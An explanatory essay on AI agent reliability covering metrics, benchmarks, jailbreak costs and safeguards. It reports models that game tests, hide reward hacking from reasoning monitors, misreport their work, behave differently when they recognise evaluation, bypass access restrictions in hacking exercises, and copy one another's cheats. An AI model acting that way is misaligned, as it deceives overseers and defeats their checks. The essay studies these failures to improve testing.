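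where cᵢ is the agent's confidence in its answer to task i, and yᵢ is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.91, but its confidence gives no hint about which answers to check. If its accuracy rises to 99% and it always reports 99%, its score rises to 0.99 and the confidence is still no help in choosing what to check. Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as independent of accuracy, but this one is not fully independent.

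The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Safety has a separate score,

1 − P(violation) × E(severity given a violation),

where the severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 1%. If the serious violation is deleting a company's customer records, nobody would consider these agents equally safe.

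Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average for roughly this reason. An average would let an agent offset rare disasters by being consistent and well calibrated, so they recommend a hard constraint against any fall in the safety metrics. The separate safety score still has part of the problem, because it averages over violations and counts the worst possible violation as equal to only four minor ones. Anyone using it for a real decision should look at the serious violations individually.

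### What the agents did

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA provided 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers, looks up bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

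Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They also used a model to help write five rewordings of each task. In addition, they made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed the formats of dates and data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

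Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistency may be easier in customer service because the agent has fewer actions to choose from, though they do not rule out other explanations, such as the difficulty of the tasks.

The average hides large differences between the metrics. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well but did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, especially on GAIA. One might expect the opposite, since a timeout, unlike a rewording, is a real obstacle. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may choose another web search and then move further from the right answer with each step.

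Outcome consistency remained low for all the models. The agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, which the study calls a "what but not when" pattern. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because large models have more ways to solve a task. However, a model that fails a hard task every time also counts as consistent, so this result is not a good reason to prefer a small model.

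Recent models, particularly Anthropic's, have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but they have improved less at telling which of their answers are wrong. On GAIA, this ability has not clearly improved, and it got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench it generally improved, but for most models, accepting only high-confidence answers still worked no better than picking answers at random. An airline that used one of these models and sent only low-confidence cases to its staff would therefore miss many errors.

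The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But there were only 130 runs per agent, five for each of 26 tasks. Even if an agent broke no rules in any of them, and the runs were independent, the zero-failure rule would support only a claim of fewer than about 2.3 violations per 100 runs.

Rabanser and colleagues believe their metrics could have given early warning of several real failures, including one in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Nobody ran these tests before the failures happened. The metrics may give warning of frequent failures, but if an agent deletes a database once in 10,000 sessions, running each task five times will almost certainly not reveal the problem.

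The study has other limits, most of them listed in the paper. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each agent used only one set of surrounding software per benchmark. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The study also left out deliberate attacks. It used only 26 tasks from τ-bench, so each task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points, and small differences between models on that benchmark mean little.

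Reliability still needs to be measured as models get better. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is never wrong is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that agents are far from perfect accuracy and that researchers keep writing harder tasks. In safety work, even a very low average failure rate can hide a small group, such as wheelchair users, whom a person detector always misses.

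Agents built on newer models still fail often on realistic work. The ShellBench benchmark gives agents 100 everyday tasks, such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. Its designers modelled the tasks on more than 10 million real interactions with agents and included outdated records and, in some cases, malicious instructions. Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, reports that the best of 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of the tasks. Across all the models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check.

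### The same model for different users

A system's failure rate depends on what people ask it to do, as the operational profile in the factory example showed. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that a language model therefore has no single reliability. Claims about its reliability, Zhao says, should specify the users, their requirements and the conditions of use.

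In one of Zhao's examples, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the model would answer about 87% correctly. For a user with the opposite mix, the same model would answer about 59% correctly. An average of the two scores would understate the model's reliability for the first user and overstate it for the second.

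Users also phrase the same request differently. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of the prompt, and not its meaning, moved the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. An operational profile that lists only the kinds of request will miss this. The remedy is to add a second distribution, K(x | d), the probability that a given group of users will express request d as the particular input x. The failure probability then becomes

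Σ Op(d) × Σ K(x | d) × F(x),

where the first sum runs over requests, the second over ways of expressing each request, and F(x) is the chance that the model gives an unacceptable answer to x.

Suppose a customer service model fails once in 1,000 requests in standard English and once in 20 in a regional dialect. Customers who always use standard English see a failure rate of 0.1%. Those who use the dialect half the time see about 2.6%, even if they ask about the same things.

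Zhao uses a similar service to show what a proper claim might look like. For a specified group of customers, the company would accept a specified version of the service only if it was 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations about billing disputes ended in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or disclosure of private account details. By the zero-failure rule, about 120 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough to meet this hypothetical threshold, provided they were typical of those customers.

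Most benchmarks are not designed for this purpose. Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that support a decision to accept a system. A driving instructor repeats the manoeuvres that a learner finds hard, while an examiner follows a route meant to resemble ordinary driving. Someone looking for faults should choose difficult and unusual cases, but a model's failure rate on those cases is not its failure rate in use. The questions in DeepMind's exam were chosen because models got them wrong, so the exam is closer to a test that looks for faults.

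The number of faults is also a poor guide to reliability. Removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. A developer who fixes every strange answer that people post online may therefore do little for users who depend on the model every day.

Zhao disagrees with Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton about how much of classical reliability engineering applies to language models and agents. The Princeton team thinks engineers cannot yet use the classical definition of reliability for agents because it requires a clear notion of failure, a known mix of tasks and stated operating conditions. An agent may encounter any web page or instruction, and it may reach the right result by breaking a rule. The team therefore measures behaviour now and leaves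 formal definitions for later. Zhao thinks the classical definition still holds and that only the modelling has become harder.

Zhao's approach looks feasible for a service that answers billing questions and cannot change accounts, because the company can define a failure and sample its own conversations. The Princeton team's argument is stronger for an agent with access to a whole computer, since nobody can list everything it will be asked to do. Zhao's proposal is also a research plan, whose six strands nobody has yet combined and tested on a real service.

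### How long a task an agent can finish

Agents can also fail because a task is long. If an agent gets each step right 97.8% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task, it will fail more than half of 32-step tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR also calculates the horizon for an 80% success rate, which is much shorter.

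A simple model shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Assume that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h).

For an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this gives the following lengths.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
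| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |
| 99.998% (the factory's target with the curtain) | 1.7 seconds |

Real agents do not follow this model exactly. They sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, and some short tasks contain a step that an agent never gets right. METR instead fits an S-shaped curve to an agent's results on tasks of many lengths. This works well near a 50% success rate, where there are plenty of both successes and failures, but at high success rates the curve depends on a few failures on short tasks.

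Benchmark errors matter most at high levels of reliability. If the answer key is wrong for one task in 100, a perfect agent will appear to succeed only 99% of the time, so the benchmark can't be used to measure a 99.9% horizon. Almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks had errors before researchers removed them. A long 50% horizon is good evidence that an agent can do difficult work, but it is very little help in judging whether the agent can do a simple job 100,000 times without failing.

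### Compared with what safety functions require

On a single attempt, the top model on DeepMind's exam got 2.2% of questions wrong, which is 1,100 times the failure rate the factory can accept with a light curtain. The best agent on ShellBench failed 37.5% of its tasks, almost 19,000 times that rate. These comparisons are loose, because errors such as miscounting coffee mugs are harmless and DeepMind chose questions that models find hard. A 2.2% failure rate would fall in the band for SIL 1, the least demanding safety level, but only for equipment that has to act less than about once a year.

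Rabanser and colleagues cite a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 for SIL 4, the most demanding level. The standard itself is less strict for equipment that rarely has to act, which qualifies for that level with fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands. These benchmarks could not come close to confirming either rate. Even if a model earned credit for all 136 families in DeepMind's exam, and those families were a random sample of a larger set, the zero-failure rule would still allow a failure rate of about one family in 45 across the larger set.

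Benchmarks are much better at ruling systems out than at showing that they are reliable enough. A person detector that misses 2.2% of approaches has less than a 4% chance of getting through 150 of them without a miss, so the factory could reject it within a few hours, without testing 150,000 approaches. Repeated runs can also rule out an agent with little effort. If it gives different answers when it handles the same refund request five times, it isn't reliable enough to issue refunds alone.

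Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work. They also warn that developers could train agents to score well without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could treat a good score as enough reason to release an agent. An airline could reasonably use published scores to decide which agents to try. But before letting an agent issue refunds, the airline would need to test it on its own customers' requests, using its own refund rules and a maximum failure rate chosen in advance.

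## When good test results do not carry over to real use

Suppose the airline runs this test and the agent passes. The agent may still do worse with real customers, because the result holds only for conditions like those in the test, and nobody can be sure that the test reproduced real conditions.

### Conditions the tests left out

The factory's claim covers people in its standard work clothes. Suppose the network misses one in 100,000 of them, half the allowed rate. Then the factory changes its clothing supplier, and the new jackets have hoods. If the network misses one in 100 people with their hoods up, five such approaches a year are enough to double the overall miss rate, to the allowed limit. Nobody wore a hood in the test, so running it a thousand times longer would not have revealed the problem.

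Engineers call such a difference between test and use a distribution shift. Language models can be sensitive to much smaller ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, describes an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra very hard simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Testing only the second wording would have underestimated the rate under the first by a factor of 30.

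Two of OpenAI's own tests of whether a model respects restrictions also gave very different results. Astra never tried to get around a refusal when a second AI model had blocked one of its commands, but when the obstacle was something like an "access denied" error, it looked for a way around in 19% of runs.

Byrnes made the same point with his example of a car that works on a dry indoor track and fails in cold rain. In the discussion under *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he partly accepts the reply that engineers can still make AI dependable at narrow tasks. He is willing to believe that a language model could do one specific thing in one specific situation 99.99% of the time. Another commenter, who has long worked on large cloud systems, says that beyond about 99.9%, each further gain in reliability takes far more resources than the last, partly because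 engineers have to leave out any feature too complicated to prove correct. Narrow tasks are therefore the best candidates, provided that the operator controls the conditions. The factory has some of that control because it can test new jackets before handing them out, while an airline cannot choose what its customers write.

Byrnes disputes the view that developers will find and fix such problems as AI improves gradually. If a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he argues, it does not help to explode one with a tenth of the yield first and then one with two tenths. This is a good argument when the first serious failure would be irreversible, but it is much weaker for an AI agent that handles airline refunds, because the airline can find and repay its early mistakes.

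The usual remedy is to sample test conditions more widely, and real use is the best source. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra produce that turn while another program simulated the software tools. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 tasks, or about one in 1,600. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 such flags on the same tasks. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI had a model try to pick the real record from each pair of real and simulated records. It picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

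OpenAI warns that its staff use the model differently from its customers, so the rate may not hold outside the company. The replayed tasks are also old, and people may well give a better model harder work. A developer can look for such changes by comparing requests made after release with those in the test, but it will find only the differences it thinks to check for.

### Attackers who choose the input

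Someone who wants a system to fail will search for inputs that make it fail. If one wording in a million makes a model give a dangerous answer, ordinary users will rarely come across it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and see a failure rate close to 100%.

Attackers can also keep trying until one attempt succeeds, so pass@k is the relevant measure of their chances. The security company Gray Swan tested whether malicious instructions in material that Astra reads could make it do harm, such as stealing data. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Astra would resist about 99.4% of attempts, but an attacker who made 500 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real scenarios vary, so attacks would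 succeed sooner in some and might never succeed in others.

The cost of a successful attack is often more informative than a failure rate. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts across four frontier models under identical conditions and calculated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and FAR.AI calls it universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons or hacking.

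FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one in this way would probably cost more than $14,000. It jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for under $300 each. For Grok, an attack that worked in every field cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24.

FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. On some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. An attacker also pays for a jailbreak only once and can then reuse it or give it away, and $14,000 is not much for a criminal group. The low price of jailbreaking some models matters even to developers of well-defended ones, because an attacker who is refused by one model can try another. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use, so the gap between the models is probably due more to developers'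 effort than to a lack of scientific knowledge.

The remedy is red-teaming, which means paying people to attack the system before others do. Developers also need to know whether they have fixed a weakness or only blocked the attacks they have already seen, so half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests come from an automated attacker that OpenAI did not use in training. In longer tests, OpenAI counts a success only if the model withstands every attempt. But a red team that finds nothing shows only that those people found nothing with that budget. Byrnes observes that, despite years of work, nobody has made a language model that attackers could not jailbreak. The comparison also dates quickly, since OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since July.

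Attacks are less of a concern in the factory, because anyone who fooled the network would risk being hit by the robot arm. However, a worker tired of false alarms might notice that the network fails to detect people in a certain jacket, and start wearing one to avoid setting them off.

### Models that recognise tests

Testers assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. This is reasonable for the factory's network, which classifies an image the same way no matter who took it. But a language model can often tell that a scenario is artificial, and may then act differently.

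Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its testers "I think you're testing me", and that such behaviour appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Newer models show much higher rates, though the methods differ. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found that its written reasoning mentioned being under test in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's readings of its models' internal activity connected test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5.

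How much test recognition weakens the evidence depends on which tests a model recognises. Suppose a model recognises a random half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other half provide evidence, so the upper bound on its failure rate after n clean trials rises from 3/n to 6/n. A developer could make up for that by running twice as many tests. But recognition is probably not random. Scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour tend to be contrived, so the model may recognise exactly the tests that matter most. A clean record could then provide no evidence about how the model behaves in similar situations in real use, however many tests the developer runs.

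In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If the runs in which Astra recognised the test were random, recognition could explain only a small part of that difference. Apollo still concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had little time for testing.

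Developers can check whether a model behaves differently when told that it is in a test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a developer could easily repeat it on a larger scale. The result is also relevant to Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

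Recognising a test can also make a model look worse or more capable than it is. A model may be careless if it thinks nothing is real, and the AI Security Institute could not tell how far this explained Astra's attacks in its simulated exercises. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model recognised a web search benchmark and decrypted the answers. A model can also be wrong about being in a test. Anthropic describes four incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

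More realistic tests make test recognition less likely. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of cases, far below the rate in Apollo's scenarios. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, although that traffic came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that Astra's improvement isn't just an effect of spotting tests, but this check covers only recognition that the models put into words. OpenAI warns that reasoning about grading and oversight may stop being readable as training continues.

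Anthropic has also tried suppressing the internal activity associated with test recognition, which could reveal what a model does when it does not suspect a test. The method depends on finding the right activity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than the company believes. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but gives little or no estimate of how much this changes its behaviour. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs that estimate.

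### Training against the test

When a test reveals a failure, developers naturally train the system until it passes. The training may remove the fault, or only the signs of it that the test can detect. If the factory's supplier retrains the network on every image it missed, the network will probably get those images right, but this is very weak evidence that it will handle the next unfamiliar jacket correctly.

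Choosing among versions has a similar effect, even without further training. A camera system whose miss rate is exactly at the factory's limit has a 5% chance of getting through 150,000 approaches without a miss. If the supplier tests ten such systems, the chance that at least one passes and can be submitted is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Fortune (2026) says that re-running tests under different conditions to maximise scores is a known practice in the AI industry, and reports that some experts suspected it in Astra's case. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI had not given the number of items in one of its tests for factual errors. Without that number and the number of attempts, outsiders cannot tell how much weight to give a good score.

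Experimental evidence supports the fear of the reliability engineer writing for MIRI that training can turn an evident failure into a hidden one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. By reading a model's reasoning, a monitor could detect when the model was cheating on coding tasks. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. Vaid also cites a later study in which models learned to hide their intentions this way even though training penalised only their final actions.

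Hidden cheating can mislead careful reviewers. When peralice's group ran its own benchmark on Fable 5.2, the model appeared to cheat in almost none of the test environments. peralice skimmed the few runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, read the model's account of its work, and at first thought the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. It also cheated on a task from another benchmark with exploitable flaws. A falling rate of detected cheating therefore needs checking by hand, though this case does not show that training caused the misreporting.

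In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR believes ordinary tests before release cannot determine whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Taken to the extreme, this reasoning would make every good result suspicious, so developers need tests that can distinguish a real improvement from a concealed failure.

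Held-out tests, which developers keep out of training, are the main remedy. A large gap between scores on familiar and new tests is a warning sign. In one OpenAI test, very hard hacking tasks came with an unauthorised shortcut planted nearby. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on imitations of this test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. It built the two tests of blocked commands and error messages after Astra's training had finished, and Astra's failure rates on them were 0% and 19%. Sol's failure rate on the second was 64%, so Astra seems to have learned something general, but a developer that saw only the two results with no failures would have been far too confident in it.

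Once developers change a model in response to its results on a held-out test, the test has influenced the model, and they need a new test. New tests may miss the same problems as the old ones, especially if the same people write them.

### Agents that copy one another

Companies increasingly run groups of agents that read and build on one another's work, and tests of single agents can miss failures that spread through a group. Vaid measured this in 17 experiments, published in November 2026, using programming problems that each included one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code and made the faulty test pass.

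When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submitted code, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Copying explains only part of the rise from 7%. The team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 44% cheated without seeing anyone else's work. In another experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

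From a 7% failure rate measured on single agents, a tester would expect about one agent in a team of 16 to cheat. But there is a 69% chance that at least one does, and if all the agents then see in the record that the cheat was accepted, about 15 of the 16 can be expected to cheat in the next round.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected cheats in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, but even a rejected one shows other agents a method that works.

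Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Developers could check their own records for the same pattern.

The effect did not carry over to a second problem, where none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

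Cheating can also start and spread without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical theorems. One found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproved statement became trivially true. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. According to tbreak, the group "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. tbreak also reports that about 24% of the agents objected, for example by warning others, but had no way to stop the cheating.

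The spread of misbehaviour between agents is harder to measure outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* examines a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The agents exchanged ideas on a message board, but they were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of the apparent influence may therefore be agents with the same tendency gathering in one place. Vaid avoids this problem by deciding in advance what each agent in the experiments sees.

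Vaid recommends testing models in groups, where they can see one another's graded work. He also recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. In the experiments, after an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat, but 82% cheated if the record already showed it as accepted.

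OpenAI has begun to test how its models respond to messages from other agents. Astra followed none of the improper instructions on a simulated message board, while Sol followed them in 52% of runs. But OpenAI says these tests do not cover communication between agents working for the same user, which it has noticed internally.

Group tests also provide less evidence than separate tests of the same number of agents, because agents that copy one another are not independent trials. A network of 256 agents may count as little more than one trial. Vaid ran 12 such networks. Even if cheating had spread in none of them, it could still spread in up to about 22% of similar networks, according to the zero-failure rule.

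## Adding safeguards around a component that sometimes fails

When testing cannot show that an AI component fails rarely enough, engineers can design the rest of the system to limit the harm from those failures. The factory's light curtain limits that harm, so the owners can accept a camera system that misses people 1,000 times as often as they could accept without it.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) base their approach on surrounding the AI with simpler parts, at least one of which engineers understand well enough to vouch for.

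### Guards that engineers can verify

A guard checks what an AI system does and steps in when a check fails. Suppose an AI flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Engineers can verify both systems with their usual methods, without knowing why the AI flew towards the boundary.

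A guard can check either the AI's commands or their effects. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) points out that checking commands limits how clever the AI can be, because the guard rejects any command it cannot recognise as acceptable, including good ones. Checking effects gives the AI more freedom, but it works only if the system changes slowly enough for the guard to act in time, and in the factory the guard has only 1.25 seconds.

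Winther and Fredriksen also consider a plant whose engineers add AI to a control program they already trust. A monitor hands control back to the old program when the AI runs into problems. If the plant has no separate safety system, the engineers have to show that the monitor hands over before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old program can recover from there, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old program from working. If all three run on one computer, for example, the AI might use up the memory that the old program needs.

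Guards are hardest to build when they need AI to detect the danger. Ordinary software can check whether a driverless car's planned path crosses a pedestrian's, but it needs the pedestrian's location, which comes from neural networks. If the networks miss her, the guard will approve a path that crosses hers. Engineers therefore have to choose between a more capable guard that they can't verify and a cruder one without AI that they can, such as radar with automatic braking. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which such radar systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions.

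An airline that lets an AI agent issue refunds has the same problem. A few lines of ordinary code can block any refund larger than the ticket price, but judging whether a customer's account of a missed connection justifies a refund probably takes another language model.

### Making the job easier

Sometimes engineers can change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which would not need sophisticated perception if it ran on its own track instead of sharing the road. The factory could put a fence around the robot arm, with a gate that cuts the power when opened. The fence and gate would be much easier to verify than a neural network, but production would stop whenever someone entered, and the owners may have bought the camera system to avoid those stops.

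A less drastic option is to use several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. A car might rely on radar and emergency braking in slow traffic, and on longer-range cameras and speed control on a motorway. The car then also needs a dependable way to detect which conditions it is in. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to do without AI. Narrowing the conditions does not help a company that cannot control them, such as the developer of a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything.

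### Somewhere safe to stop

A guard also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. Railway signalling systems set their signals to "stop" when they detect certain faults, and nuclear reactors have systems that shut them down. If an AI controls a plant with a dependable shutdown system, its mistakes will mostly cause lost production rather than accidents. Winther and Fredriksen consider this a much easier problem, because the evidence can be far weaker when production is at stake than when safety is.

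Shutdowns are expensive, so nuclear plants try to avoid needing them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three layers. An ordinary control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system brings it back if it drifts out of a safe range, and a shutdown system acts if both fail. If the plant drifts out of range ten times a year and the limitation system corrects nine of those, the shutdown system acts once a year instead of ten times. The limitation system doesn't need as much assurance as the shutdown system, because the plant's safety doesn't depend on it. AI could fill the first two layers of a similar design, with conventional equipment as the last.

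Some systems cannot immediately reach a safe state when a component fails. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a collision. Switching off an AI agent halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable. These systems need something that keeps working after the failure, usually a backup.

### Why the probabilities do not multiply

A system and its backup are more likely to fail together than separate tests of each would suggest, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to treat the failures as independent and calculate that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together only once in 100 million. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards.

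Smoke could do this in the factory. Thick smoke would block the curtain's beams and stop the arm, which is safe. But suppose thinner smoke hides people from the camera and also scatters the curtain's light, so that its receivers still register light when someone walks through. The curtain now fails in 1 of 100 camera misses instead of 1 in 1,000. The expected number of injuries a year rises from 0.5p to

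500 × p × 1/100 = 5p,

where p is the camera system's miss rate. To keep to one injury in 100,000 years, p must fall from 2 in 100,000 to 2 in a million. By the zero-failure rule, the factory then needs 1.5 million clean approaches instead of 150,000. At one approach a minute, day and night, the test would take almost three years instead of 15 weeks.

Very little smoke is enough to do this. If 9 of every 1,000 camera misses happen in smoke that blinds the curtain, and the curtain fails at its usual rate in the other misses, it fails in about 1 in 100 misses overall. A camera system at its original limit misses someone about once in ten years, so smoke needs to cause a miss only about once in 1,100 years, and no factory has records that could rule this out.

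The general formula shows why rare failures are so sensitive to dependence. If two barriers fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the naive answer. In the smoke example, the second term is nine times as large, even though the correlation is only about 0.0013.

Testing the barriers together would show how often both miss an approach, but that may happen only 2 times in 100 million. To confirm a rate that low, the factory would need 150 million approaches without a miss, the same impossible number it would need without the curtain. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can feasibly validate independence for systems like these.

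They are more optimistic about guards so simple that engineers can be confident they contain no faults. A faultless guard does not fail on hard cases, so it shares no failures with the AI. If engineers are 99% sure that a guard is faultless, they can reasonably expect it and the AI to fail together at no more than 1% of the AI's own failure rate. This argument covers design mistakes, but not parts that wear out or hazards missing from the specification, such as smoke.

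The factory's best response is to choose a barrier that fails for different reasons than the camera does. A pressure-sensitive floor mat does not depend on light, so smoke would not affect it. The owners would still have to look for other causes that could make both fail, such as a faulty controller that doesn't respond to stop signals from either one.

More sensors do not help if the system combines their data badly. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path.

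### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. Some designs ran two versions and compared their outputs. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways used a system that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. This protects passengers unless both programs make the same dangerous mistake.

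In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat that called for launching an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more.

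Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and the same program from California also failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, these two programs would probably never have failed together.

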